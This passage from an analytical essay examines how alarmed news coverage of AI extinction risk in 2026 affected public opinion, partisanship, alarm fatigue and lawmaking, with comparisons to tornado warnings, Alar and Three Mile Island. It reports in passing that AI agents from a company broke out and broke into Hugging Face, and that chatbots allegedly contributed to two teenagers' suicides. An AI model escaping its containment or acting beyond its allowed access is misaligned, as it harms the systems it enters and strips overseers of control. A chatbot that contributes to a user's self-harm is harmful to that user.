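Quinnipiac's figure for its daily-life question instead fell from 55% in March to 53% in September, which the pollsters called little changed. The Hugging Face break-in and a summer of stories about it came between the two polls. The result may be flat partly because the question is about people's own lives. A viewer can finish a segment on human extinction more worried about the species but no more worried about the chatbot at work. The result also fits Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, in which extinction headlines changed views of everyday harms very little.

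Even a clear rise could have had several causes. Candidates were campaigning on data centres before the November midterm elections, people were worried about their jobs, and OpenAI's troubles had continued. The effect of the warnings is also hard to separate from the effect of press coverage, since Amodei and Altman can reach large audiences without a newspaper. A stronger design would survey the same people again. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026) reports interviews with 1,320 adults between 16 June and 19 July, of whom 1,241 had also answered in February or March. Interviewing them again and asking what news they had seen could show who changed their minds and whether those who followed the news more closely changed more.

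YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* suggests that worry also increased outside the United States. The American election campaign is therefore unlikely to fully explain the longer trend.

### Concern without priority

The case for alarmed coverage depends more on salience than on concern. Many people were already concerned about AI, but the issue had almost no salience.

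*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters conducted from 29 May to 3 June 2026. It found that 27% thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all voters expected extinction and did not name AI, so only about 7% of those who expected extinction (two in 27) made AI a priority, against 5% or 6% of everybody else. Rounding makes these small shares imprecise, but voters who thought AI would probably end humanity were hardly more likely than others to make it a priority.

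Some voters may have answered the extinction question without much conviction. Others may have meant their answer but see nothing a politician could do, which would be the efficacy problem again. The Irish Times columnist Linehan (2026), in *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, complained that the September coverage left people short of answers. Prices and wages also compete for the two places on the list, and they are more immediate concerns even for voters who fear extinction in ten years.

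The salience of AI had far more room to rise than concern about it did, and two weeks of front-page coverage usually raises salience. The main September results don't test whether that happened. In one, 69% said they had followed the story, but that takes less interest than ranking AI above the cost of living. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% thought it more important that the United States develop AI safely, and 23% that it keep its lead over other countries. Both options were about AI, so a person who never thinks about the subject could pick one. Comparing answers to Gallup's open question about the country's most important problem between August and October would be a much better measure. Whether any gain outlasted the headlines is a separate question.

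*AI message testing August 2026* (Engagious, 2026) found that respondents supported six policies, including a compulsory "kill switch" for use in a crisis and stronger export controls on AI chips, whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. If this is right, alarming unconcerned people would not create many new supporters of regulation, since they already support it. It could only make them care enough to vote or write a letter about it.

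After three weeks of headlines about runaway AI, the public was more worried about people misusing AI. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more worried about humans using AI to do harm and 33% about autonomous agents doing harm.

### The charge of an orchestrated campaign

Trump's allies had a more elaborate version of his "hoax" claim. David Sacks, his AI adviser, had for some time described a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden administration officials. As the warnings spread, Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested that they were a coordinated "psyop", or psychological operation, tied to the elections and to competition from open-source AI. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, noted that Trump was adding his own grievances to a story already popular in Silicon Valley.

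Some facts make suspicion reasonable. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and some investors talked of a valuation of up to two trillion dollars. Warnings that a company's product might end the world also make the product sound powerful. Critics argue that regulation would protect the largest firms from newer rivals. Hubinger and Marks both worked for Anthropic, and their posts appeared within a day or so of Coxon's.

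The public events look more like people responding to one another than carrying out a plan. Coxon attacked his own employer as well as OpenAI and left the industry, which is an unlikely way to advertise. Hubinger said his company had no plan for its central safety problem, which few firms would choose to make public before a share sale. The first market reaction was a fall in stock prices.

The sceptics' explanations contradict each other. Some say the companies want regulation because it would help them, while Trump asked why any industry would seek rules that would drive it "into oblivion and bankruptcy". This doesn't prove the warnings sincere. Over months of private conversations, VandeHei and Allen got the impression that insiders had become more frightened, but a determined sceptic can discount their testimony. Still, anyone alleging a coordinated campaign needs more evidence than the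 timing.

Public distrust could have made people more likely to believe the charge. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. That distrust can give people a reason to ignore Altman's warnings, but also a reason to want someone else in charge of safety.

### Reactance and party cues

Two bodies of research offer explanations of why a warning might harden opposition, and they make different predictions.

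The psychologist Jack Brehm proposed in 1966 that people who feel pushed towards a belief or an action try to protect their freedom to choose, and may move in the opposite direction. His theory, known as reactance, implies that heavy, insistent coverage in September would have made some viewers less concerned than before, whatever politicians said about it.

According to research on party cues, few people have time to study most issues, so they adopt the positions of politicians they trust. In political scientist John Zaller's 1992 account, people who follow the news move together while the leaders of both parties agree, and split along party lines once the leaders disagree. Concern should therefore have risen in both parties during the week when Kelly, Cruz and Luna were all calling for action, then started to diverge after 14 September, most of all among people who follow politics closely.

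Polls broken down by party and ideology allow a rough check. The 2025 figures come from Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, and the last row comes from YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

| What respondents said | When | Democrats or liberals | Republicans or conservatives | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
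| Concerned about AI ending humanity (YouGov) | 2023 | 42% | 45% | −3 |
| More concerned than excited (Pew Research Center) | June 2025 | 51% | 50% | 1 |
| Concerned about a technology ending the human race (YouGov) | February–March 2026 | 46% | 37% | 9 |
| More concerned than excited (Pew Research Center) | June 2026 | 56% | 49% | 7 |
| Concerned about AI ending humanity (YouGov) | September 2026 | 61% | 44% | 17 |
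| AI risks are very serious (YouGov) | 18–21 September 2026 | 53% | 29% | 24 |

There is little support for reactance. Over three years that ended in the loudest AI coverage so far, concern about AI ending humanity went from 45% to 44% among conservatives, while liberals became more worried. The conservative average could hide people moving in opposite directions, or a rise before September followed by a fall during it. Still, these figures don't show a backlash in the sense of coverage making ordinary conservatives less afraid. The documented backlash came from the president, his advisers and commentators.

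The party-cue account does better, but the partisan gap existed before September. Pew Research Center asked the same question in June 2025 and June 2026 and found that Democrats had become more concerned while Republicans' level of concern had not changed. Democrats and Republicans viewed AI companies about equally favorably in 2024, but by May 2026 Democrats had become much more hostile and Republicans friendlier, according to The Washington Times (2026). Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found that by February Democrats had also become more likely than Republicans to doubt that the government could regulate AI well.

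The most likely cue for all of this long predates the hoax posts. Trump revoked the previous administration's order on AI oversight when he returned to office in 2025 and has championed the industry since. Democrats could learn to associate AI with him, and Republicans to associate it with American success, without seeing any stories about extinction.

The September gaps look wider than the earlier ones, at 17 and 24 points against 7 and 9. Some of the difference may be due to the "hoax" posts, and some is certainly due to the questions. Liberals and conservatives usually differ more than Democrats and Republicans do, since each party contains moderates, and asking who finds a risk "very serious" picks out people with strong feelings. YouGov's panel is also of the kind that Roser excluded. Without polls that put the same question to the same sort of sample in late August and late September,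 nobody can say how much of the widening happened in September.

Many Republican voters also disagreed with the president. About half were more concerned than excited about AI in June, and 29% still called its risks very serious in the week after he called those fears a hoax.

The August message test suggests that the choice of messenger also mattered. Engagious told respondents to worry about catastrophic risks because Musk, Altman and Amodei, who run AI companies, were warning about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. The test came weeks before Trump's posts, so his supporters were already unmoved by that argument, and he may have been following their opinion as much as shaping it. September's coverage relied on the same three men. Testing the same warning on conservatives with a general, a pastor or a Republican senator as the messenger would show whether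 they doubt the danger itself or only distrust the people describing it.

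## Whether repeated alarms wear people out

In 2023, leading scientists and executives publicly warned that AI could cause human extinction, and by September 2026 several safety researchers had resigned in protest. If the press keeps sounding the alarm, people may stop responding, even to warnings that deserve a response.

Critics use the word "fatigue" for three different processes. People can turn their attention to the next story without changing their opinion of the risk. They can go numb, so that they notice and believe a warning but feel little. Or they can lose trust because earlier warnings seemed not to come true. Attention may return when something new happens, numbness might call for fewer stories, and lost trust calls for more accurate ones.

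### The issue-attention cycle

In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described a five-stage "issue-attention cycle" in which American interest in problems such as pollution rises and falls.

1. **Pre-problem.** Some experts and campaigners are alarmed, but the public pays little attention. Downs thought conditions were usually worse at this stage than when the public became interested.
2. **Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm.** A dramatic event makes people aware of the problem, and they feel confident that society can solve it.
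3. **Realising the cost.** People learn that a solution would take a lot of money and sacrifice, partly because some of them benefit from whatever causes the problem.
4. **Gradual decline.** Some people get discouraged, some push the subject out of their minds and others get bored. Usually another issue is entering the second stage.
5. **Post-problem.** The issue gets only occasional bursts of attention, but agencies and programmes set up during the enthusiasm often survive.

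The last stage means a short burst of attention can still reduce risk if it leads to a lasting institution. In the United States, organisational activity in a policy area has tended to peak with public concern or soon after.

The week of Coxon's resignation resembles the alarmed half of the second stage. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described an online panic after "millions discovered" that AI researchers routinely estimate the chance of human extinction. Researchers had discussed such estimates for years, but they were new to much of the public. The enthusiasm that also marks the second stage was missing, since one of the insiders giving the warning said his company had no plan for the problem. The third stage came early, with Trump arguing within a week that strict rules would bankrupt the industry.

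AI may not follow the cycle to the end, though. Downs thought issues fade partly because they stop being exciting, and AI companies keep releasing products that give reporters something new to write about.

### What people searched for

Trippenbach and colleagues tracked public interest in AI risk through Google searches from August 2021 to September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when the one-sentence extinction statement came out, but they rose from a very low base. The Bletchley Park summit that November had little effect on searches. Another small peak in August 2025 was a by-product of a much larger rise in searches for "AI suicide".

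Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until the press reported a Californian teenager's suicide in late August 2025. Two earlier suicide stories, in April 2023 and October 2024, had raised searches for "AI suicide" but not for regulation. If repetition alone wore people out, the third story should have had the weakest effect.

Google reports search interest relative to the highest point on the chart, so one term with a huge peak makes the others look flat. "Near zero" therefore means few searches compared with that peak, and many people may still have searched. Trippenbach and colleagues also warn that search patterns are volatile and do not necessarily predict lasting mobilisation.

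Combining several search terms makes the measure less dependent on any one phrase. *Coupled-NeuralHP* (2026) combines American searches for 20 AI-related terms into a monthly index of public attention. The researchers checked the index against the share of people who told Pew Research Center that they had heard a lot about AI, and found a correlation of 0.57, but they had only three data points. With so few points, a correlation at least that strong would appear more than half the time even if the two measures were unrelated, so the check does little to validate the index.

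Online discussion suggests a change of subject more than a loss of interest. On Reddit's ChatGPT forum, the share of posts about societal collapse and existential threats fell from 1.9% in the early period to 1.3% by April 2025, according to *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026). Predictions about AI's future fell from 5.6% to 1.7%. Posts about privacy rose from 0.8% to 2.6%, while those about AI's effects on society and its controversies barely changed, from 4.5% to 4.4%. However, people who choose to join a chatbot forum may not represent the public, and the forum's membership may have changed over the period.

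The number of reports in the AI Incident Database kept rising through 2025, so there is no sign yet that alarming stories come in cycles.

### From the 2024 resignations to the autumn of 2026

Several safety researchers have issued public warnings on leaving AI companies, which gives a rough test of whether such stories lose their power with repetition. Fortune (2026) compared Coxon's departure with those of Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike from OpenAI in May 2024 and Mrinank Sharma from Anthropic in February 2026. Coxon's drew by far the largest audience. His post had more than 110 million views by the next day and more than 150 million a day later.

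A view on X means the site displayed a post, not that someone read it, but the trend is still the opposite of what wear-out would produce.

Fortune attributes this to a change in the audience. In 2024, much of the public saw the turmoil at OpenAI as an internal company drama. By September 2026, most Americans opposed the rapid building of data centres, and many worried about their electricity bills. The July break-in had also given people a concrete reason to think companies might lose control of their systems. AI still ranked only 29th of 39 issues in a January 2026 survey by Blue Rose Research (2026), but it had gained more importance over the previous year than any other.

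In October, some commentators shifted their attention from the danger to the people warning about it. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, revived the charge that such warnings also serve as advertising. IBTimes UK was still covering extinction as news on 28 October, when *Former Google Engineer Believes AI Could Wipe Out Humanity Within 10 Years* (2026) reported that Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, put the risk above 50% and had stopped saving for retirement. Soares had been warning about AI for years, and the detail about his savings gave the story something new.

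How far attention fell in October and November is still unclear. A few articles show that editors were still willing to cover the subject, but not how many did or how many people read the stories. The November elections competed for space, so a fall in AI stories that month would not by itself mean that readers were tired of them. Comparing monthly counts of stories and searches from August to December with those for the same months a year earlier would give a better answer.

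### Numbness

Numbness is harder to detect than lost attention because numb people can still say they are worried. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), a commentary, describes a hypothetical reader who hears that AI may kill everyone, mentions it to someone, and then asks a chatbot to draft an email. It cites a 2025 survey in which most Americans thought AI was likely to destroy humanity, while 85% of those who had used chatbots found them helpful.

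People can behave that way and still be frightened. One person's email makes no measurable difference to the risk, so even a frightened person has little reason to write one without help. Hubinger put the chance of extinction above 10% and still works at an AI company.

Forlini (2026), who covers AI for Fortune, complained two days after Coxon's post that "another doomsday AI post" had left people anxious and unsure what to do. People who feel anxious have not gone numb to the warnings, and the column's weary tone may reflect fatigue among reporters more than among readers. A journalist on the AI beat sees nearly every warning, while many of the people in the Axios report were hearing about extinction estimates for the first time. If journalists tire first, they may stop covering a subject their readers still want to hear about.

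Polls can't settle whether repeated alarms wear people out. Trippenbach and colleagues report that concern about losing control of AI has held steady, but people who had gone numb might give the same answer as people who were still frightened. A better test would send one randomly chosen group an alarming AI story every day for a month and another group a single story at the end, then compare how both groups react to the final story.

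### Why most alarms can be wrong

In the earlier example of two newsrooms, most of the eager newsroom's alarms were false even though one case in ten was dangerous. Serious dangers may be rarer than that. Suppose 2% of reported AI incidents signal a serious danger, and the press sounds the alarm on 90% of those and on 10% of the rest. Out of 1,000 incidents, 20 are serious and 18 of them draw an alarm. The other 980 draw 98 alarms. Only 18 of the 116 alarms, about 16%, are about a serious danger.

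In general, if *p* is the share of incidents that are serious, *h* the hit rate and *f* the false-alarm rate,

share of alarms that are right = *ph* ÷ (*ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The false-alarm rate makes a large difference, as the table shows for the same 1,000 incidents.

| False-alarm rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18 | 196 | 8% |
| 10% | 18 | 98 | 16% |
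| 5% | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| 2% | 18 | about 20 | 48% |
| 1% | 18 | about 10 | 65% |

Even if the press caught all 20 serious incidents, the share of correct alarms would rise only to 17% if its false-alarm rate stayed at 10%. If 10% of incidents were serious instead of 2%, half the alarms would be correct.

Alarms can be worth heeding even when most of them are false. In the example, an incident that draws an alarm is nearly eight times as likely to be serious as the average incident, while one that draws no alarm has only a 0.2% chance of being serious. After an alarm, a precaution that would fully prevent the harm is worth taking if it costs less than about 16% of what the harm would cost. But people who have sat through many false alarms may not weigh the risk this way.

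### Tornado warnings

Weather forecasters have worried about this for decades. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019) notes that about 75% of American tornado warnings are false alarms. The share of warnings that prove false is called the false-alarm ratio, and it differs from the false-alarm rate in the table above. The imaginary press with a 10% false-alarm rate has a false-alarm ratio of 84%.

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, the economists Kevin Simmons and Dan Sutter tested whether tornadoes kill and injure more people in parts of the United States where a larger share of warnings are false alarms. They compared casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004, holding other factors constant. Where the false-alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries 14% to 32% higher. They also estimated that a fall in the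 national ratio over the period had reduced deaths by 4% to 11%.

Fewer false alarms usually mean more missed tornadoes and shorter notice. Simmons and Sutter found that false alarms and warning time affected casualties about equally, so forecasters could not save lives just by trading one for the other. Simmons still saw merit in forecasters' later decision to raise the threshold for warnings, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*.

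*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) casts doubt on how this effect would work, based on four surveys of 4,162 residents of the southeastern United States. Residents overestimated how accurate warnings were, and their estimates of the false-alarm ratio did not match their county's real one. Neither the real ratio nor the number of warnings predicted whether people took shelter. People who perceived more false alarms were more likely to act, perhaps because those who follow warnings closely also remember the false ones.

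Deaths are a more reliable measure than self-reported behaviour, which favours Simmons and Sutter. But they did not observe anyone deciding to ignore a warning, and places with many false alarms may differ from others in ways their analysis missed. If residents don't know how often their warnings are false alarms, it is hard to see how the false alarm rate could make them complacent.

Sirens in Carnation, Washington, have repeatedly gone off by mistake. Nautilus reports that the mayor drove to the evacuation site each time and found that nobody else had come. One resident said she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real. Alarm fatigue is easier to see there than among readers of AI news, because residents hear the same siren and soon learn that it was wrong, which gives them a far clearer record to judge.

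### The salt experiment

LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, tested false alarms in a laboratory. Students played the manager of a company that treats icy roads. On each of 60 nights they saw a forecast and advice from a computer, then chose whether to spend $1,000 on salt or risk a $5,000 penalty if the temperature fell below freezing. Salting was worthwhile when the chance of freezing was at least 20%. The researchers varied how readily the computer advised salting.

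The analysis covered 354 students, some of whom received no advice. The trust scale runs from 1 to 6. A compliance score of 1.00 means the advice made no difference to what people chose, and a higher score means people followed the advice more.

| Chance of freezing at which the computer advised salt | Nights with that advice | Advice that proved unnecessary | Trust | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
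| 10% | 56 | 68% | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 45 | 64% | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 30 | 60% | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 15 | 53% | 2.76 | 1.00 |

Nine more false alarms, the difference between the first two rows, lowered both trust and compliance. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*, LeClerc and Joslyn believed this was the first controlled evidence of a cry-wolf effect in weather decisions, though the effect was moderate. Cutting false alarms further did not keep helping. People trusted the most cautious computer most, but its advice had no more influence than no advice at all.

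Some students also saw the probability of freezing beside the advice. They trusted the advice more, followed it more and made better decisions, saving about $50 a night in expected costs. Cutting unnecessary advice from 68% to 60% saved about $44. Stating the odds probably protects trust because a warm night after a 30% forecast doesn't look like a mistake.

Reporters covering AI could do the same by publishing the odds with the warning, as many did in September. But Hubinger's 10% was a personal judgement about something that has never happened, whereas a weather forecaster's 30% is based on thousands of similar nights. The students also learned every night whether the advice had been right. People who read about AI seldom find out, so they may come to think past alarms were false because someone tells them so, such as a president who calls the danger a hoax.

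### Near misses and slow catastrophes

Defenders of alarmed coverage can reply that a near miss is different from a false alarm, such as a report of an escape that never took place. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the damage was limited, but the break-in was real and revealed a weakness that appeared again in September.

Whether a headline comes to look like a false alarm depends on what it claimed. "OpenAI failed to contain its agents" was true in July and remained true, but "AI is about to turn on humanity" will look false after a few quiet months, even if the same incident inspired it. Readers can take a near miss as proof that the safeguards work, since nobody was badly hurt. Successful warnings can also look mistaken. Many people remember the year 2000 computer bug as a false alarm, although programmers had spent years fixing it.

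People may be more likely to dismiss a warning when the predicted harm is slow to arrive. Black and Ashley (2011) describe earlier research in which tornado warnings reduced casualties when issued up to about 15 minutes ahead, while longer notice was linked to more deaths than no warning at all. One possible reason is that people decide the warning was false when no tornado arrives soon. The comparison with AI is loose, since people don't have to take shelter while they wait, but AI warnings often cover a decade, which gives people far more time to conclude that nothing is coming.

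In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, the political scientist Mueller (2026) thinks the public would be right to discount such warnings. He lists earlier predictions of doom that failed, including Hans Morgenthau's claim in 1979 that nothing could prevent a nuclear world war. He adds that people who forecast a 10% chance of extinction risk less embarrassment, because if humanity survives they can say they were "90 percent right".

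Mueller is correct that survival would hardly test the forecast. If someone thinks it equally likely that the risk over ten years is 10% or 0.1%, ten years without a catastrophe should lower their confidence in the higher figure only from 50% to about 47%, by Bayes' rule. Survival therefore wouldn't show that the danger was imaginary. The failed predictions on Mueller's list are good evidence against trusting anyone who sounds certain, but they are weaker evidence against AI warnings than they appear, since Morgenthau was close to certain and Hubinger was not.

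Smaller predictions with earlier deadlines offer a fairer test. The deadline for Amodei's warning that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet falls between March and September 2027. The word "might" makes the warning harder to prove wrong, but reporters can check by then how capable such agents have become, and readers can judge the next warning partly by the answer.

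## When coverage leads to laws and rules

A law can stay in force long after the attention that produced it has faded. But disasters that get the same amount of coverage don't all lead to new laws.

### Why some events change the law

The political scientist John Kingdon offered the best-known explanation in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. He argued that a "policy window" opens when three things coincide: officials see a condition as a problem, specialists have a workable proposal ready, and the politics are favourable. A proposal usually takes years of drafting and argument, and the politics depend on the public mood and on who holds office. While the window is open, someone who has been waiting with a proposal can push it through. The window closes when attention moves on or the people in office change.

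Disasters often open such windows. In *After Disaster*, Birkland examined earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, which he called focusing events. *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process* describes these events as sudden, rare and harmful, with effects that vary by time and policy area. Kingdon had used the term more loosely, but Birkland (2018) prefers to keep it for unpredictable events that push everything else off the agenda.

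Congress had argued for more than a decade about who should pay for oil spills when the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in March 1989. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act the next year. The spill made the issue urgent, but much of the law already existed as proposals.

Some AI incidents fit this pattern better than others. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was sudden and rare but did limited harm, and Coxon's resignation in September was a warning rather than an accident. When a teenager dies after months of talking to a chatbot, the harm is terrible but private, and a long time can pass before anyone outside the family connects the death to the chatbot. In such cases the first news report alerts the public, as the grounded tanker did in Alaska, so journalists have more influence over whether a window for new rules opens.

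### Availability cascades and the Alar scare

Coverage can also create an opening for a bad rule. People judge how likely something is partly by how easily examples come to mind, a shortcut psychologists call the availability heuristic. Kuran and Sunstein (1999) argued in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* that when someone voices a fear and others repeat it, each repetition can make the danger easier to recall and so more believable.

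Kuran and Sunstein thought two motives keep such a cascade going. Some people lack information and reasonably assume that the people around them know better. Others have doubts but keep quiet because doubting looks callous. The second motive matters most for lawmaking, because few officials want to tell frightened parents to wait for more research. Kuran and Sunstein also described "availability entrepreneurs", activists who try to start a cascade, and conceded that such campaigns often do good by drawing attention to neglected problems.

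One of their main examples is Alar, a chemical that American growers sprayed on apples to keep them on the tree longer and improve their colour. In February 1989 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, released a report on pesticides in children's food. It estimated that 4,700 to 6,000 of America's 22 million preschool children would eventually get cancer from Alar, according to HuffPost's *The True Alar Story III*. About 40 million viewers saw the CBS programme *60 Minutes* present the findings in front of an apple marked with a skull and crossbones.

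The Los Angeles Times' *Alar Panic Shows Power of Media to Trigger Fear* (1994) reports that schools stopped serving apples and some parents chased school buses to remove apples from lunch boxes. Growers in Washington State lost at least $125 million in six months. The Natural Resources Defense Council's estimate works out at about 240 cancers per million exposed children, while the Environmental Protection Agency first estimated 9 and later 4.

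Whether the alarm was false is still in dispute. Negin argued in *The Alar "Scare" Was for Real* that the chemical was dangerous, although viewers had mistaken a long-term risk for an immediate one. The EPA concluded in late 1989 that long-term exposure posed "unacceptable risks to public health". But a panel of international experts, British advisers and California's agriculture department all considered the traces on apples safe or the risk tiny. Negin also cited the growers' failed lawsuit against CBS as a vindication, which overstates the result. The growers lost because they could not prove the broadcast false, not because a court found it true.

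Regulators' actions on Alar fit the cascade theory less well than shoppers' actions do. The EPA began a special review of the chemical in July 1984, almost five years before the broadcast, and demanded more safety data in 1986. In May 1989, with the uproar still fresh, it went ahead with removal plans it had already announced and refused to order an emergency suspension, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Agency Admits Underestimating Exposure to Cancer-Causing Chemical*. The ban would have taken at least 18 months, so it could not have been final before November 1990. Uniroyal, the manufacturer, gave up all food uses in November 1989, according to the EPA's *Daminozide (Alar) Pesticide Canceled for Food Uses* (1989). The EPA was already moving towards a ban, so the coverage seems to have brought the end of Alar's food uses forward by about a year.

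The uproar also prompted an EPA investigation, which led the agency to raise its estimate of the share of apples treated with Alar to 15%. In *All About Alar*, the NRDC gives its campaign some credit for a stricter federal pesticide law, which Congress passed unanimously in 1996. But the NRDC is an interested party, and the law also rested on a 1993 report from the National Academy of Sciences. The uproar also led at least twelve states to make it illegal to spread unproven claims that fruit and vegetables are unsafe, which made later warnings riskier to publish.

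Alar is thus better evidence that coverage can cause a costly consumer panic than that it forces officials into bad rules. Kuran and Sunstein also wrongly imply that Alar killed pests, which suggests that they examined the policy outcome less closely than the panic.

Their worry has more support from experiments on how people think about frightening risks. *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser 2011) reports that people who read a vivid description of cancer from arsenic in water would pay about the same amount to remove the risk even when it was ten times larger. Legislators who react to extinction in the same way would support the same law whether the chance of it was 10% or 1%.

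The reaction of September 2026 had some features of a cascade. Few members of Congress can assess a claim about superintelligence, so they relied on what insiders appeared to believe. But doubters are harder to silence when the president is one of them. After Trump called the danger a hoax, Republicans risked far more by voicing fear than by voicing doubt. Any cascade after that was probably confined to groups that already distrusted him. Kuran and Sunstein allow for such local cascades.

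### What Three Mile Island changed

The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979 is a harder case for judging alarmed coverage, because it changed both the rules and the industry. A valve stuck open while the instruments showed it closed, operators misread the situation, and part of the reactor core melted.

The radiation did very little measurable harm. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, about two million people nearby received an average of 1 millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray. Together that makes 2,000 person-rem, or 20 person-sieverts. A cautious rule used in radiation protection assumes about 0.05 fatal cancers per person-sievert, so the expected toll is

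20 × 0.05 = 1 death

across the whole population, far too few for any study to detect.

Coverage of Three Mile Island was enormous, but less one-sided than its reputation. CBS's Walter Cronkite told viewers that "the horror tonight is that it could get much worse". A presidential commission analysed the first week of reports from the networks, wire services and major newspapers. Of the passages that were clearly alarming or clearly reassuring, 60% were reassuring, Power Magazine reports. The commission's task force on the press still called the radiation coverage "abysmally inadequate", according to the Los Angeles Times (1994), and its chairman said journalists had focused too narrowly on worst cases. The accident is therefore better evidence about the volume of coverage than about its tone.

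Regulators and companies made lasting changes after the Three Mile Island accident. The NRC tightened operator training and staffing, made plants report significant events immediately, and placed at least two resident inspectors at every plant. Within nine months, the industry had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to police its own safety, according to NEI's *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*.

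Safety improved afterwards. The NRC says that the average number of unplanned reactor shutdowns fell nearly tenfold from 1985 to 2007. This measure is useful because sudden shutdowns put extreme stress on equipment and raise the risk of a serious accident, as *Learning by Accident* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996) explains. But the NRC was assessing its own work, and operators would have gained experience over two decades anyway.

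*Lessons Learned from “Lessons Learned”* points out that the nuclear industry also learned a great deal from less severe incidents, which received much less attention. Publicity probably mattered more for expensive changes, such as resident inspectors, which companies had less reason to accept without it.

The main dispute is over how much harm the reaction did. Many people blame the Three Mile Island accident for ending the growth of American nuclear power, which would have spared many people pollution from coal. *The effect of TMI on the electric grid* (Poberejsky and Gex, 2024) compares the United States with a weighted mix of other countries that had no such accident at the time. It estimates that without the accident the United States would have about 200 more reactors, and that replacing fossil fuels would have prevented about 2.3 million premature deaths.

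Koomey and Hultman (2011), in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, think other causes mattered more than the accident. About 40% of the cancellations came before 1979, and utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. Growth in electricity demand had fallen from about 7% a year to about 3%, which left the country with far more power stations than it needed. Interest rates reached about 20% around 1980, which greatly raised the cost of plants that take years to build. France, Germany and Britain also had rising costs and delays without a comparable accident.

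Poberejsky and Gex reply that companies cancelled 32 reactors during construction between 1980 and 1984, against only 3 before the accident. But interest rates peaked in the same period, so these figures can't separate the effect of the accident from that of interest rates. Their estimate of 2.3 million deaths also depends on a long chain of assumptions, including that American reactors would by now have been about three times as powerful, so it is best treated as an upper limit.

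But even 1% of that figure would change the verdict, because it would mean the reaction to Three Mile Island caused 23,000 deaths, compared with one expected from the radiation. The new safety rules may also have prevented a worse accident, but nobody can count how many lives that saved. People who expect AI to cure diseases similarly argue that slowing it down would lead to deaths that never appear in the news. Whether coverage reduces risk depends on whether regulators respond with rules that make a technology safer or rules that mostly make it more expensive, and after 1979 they wrote some of both.

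### Two teenagers and their chatbots

The clearest case in which coverage of AI led to a law began with the deaths of two American teenagers. Sewell Setzer, 14, had become intensely attached to a character on Character.AI, an app where people talk with invented personalities. Adam Raine, 16, had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork and came to confide in it. The boys' parents sued, alleging that the chatbots had contributed to the deaths. Suicide rarely has a single cause. OpenAI denies responsibility, and Character.AI agreed to settle before trial.

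| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| February 2024 | Setzer dies in Florida |
| October 2024 | His mother, Megan Garcia, sues Character.AI; *The New York Times* reports the case; the company announces new safety features |
| January 2025 | State senator Steve Padilla introduces a bill on companion chatbots, SB 243, in California |
| April 2025 | Raine dies in California |
| August 2025 | His parents sue OpenAI; *The New York Times* reports the case; OpenAI promises changes the same day |
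| September 2025 | The Federal Trade Commission demands information from seven companies; California's legislature passes SB 243; Garcia and Raine's father testify to a Senate subcommittee; OpenAI introduces parental controls |
| October 2025 | Governor Newsom signs SB 243 and vetoes a stricter bill; two senators propose barring minors from AI companions; Character.AI says it will end open-ended chats for under-18s |
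| January 2026 | SB 243 takes effect; Character.AI and Google, which had licensed its technology, agree to settle with several families |

This case meets Kingdon's three conditions. Garcia's lawsuit and the reports about it made chatbots a recognised problem, and Padilla had a bill ready within about three months. The Raine story broke two weeks before the final votes, when Google searches for "AI regulation" rose for the first time, as Trippenbach and colleagues found. The bill was already seven months old, so coverage of Raine's death can't have produced it, but the coverage made the bill harder to vote against.

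The effects of the lawsuits and the reporting are difficult to separate. Both families' stories reached the press as their lawyers filed, and reporters used the same chat records as the lawyers. The companies announced changes within a day, before a court or the public had time to respond.

Still, the lawsuits and the coverage each contributed something the other could not. The lawsuits gave reporters detailed records, a named defendant and a story they could keep following. In 2023 newspapers had reported the death of a Belgian man who had talked at length with a chatbot, but without a lawsuit to sustain it, the story led to no comparable law. Without coverage, a lawsuit can end quietly. The settlement in January 2026 had undisclosed terms and set no precedent that another family could cite.

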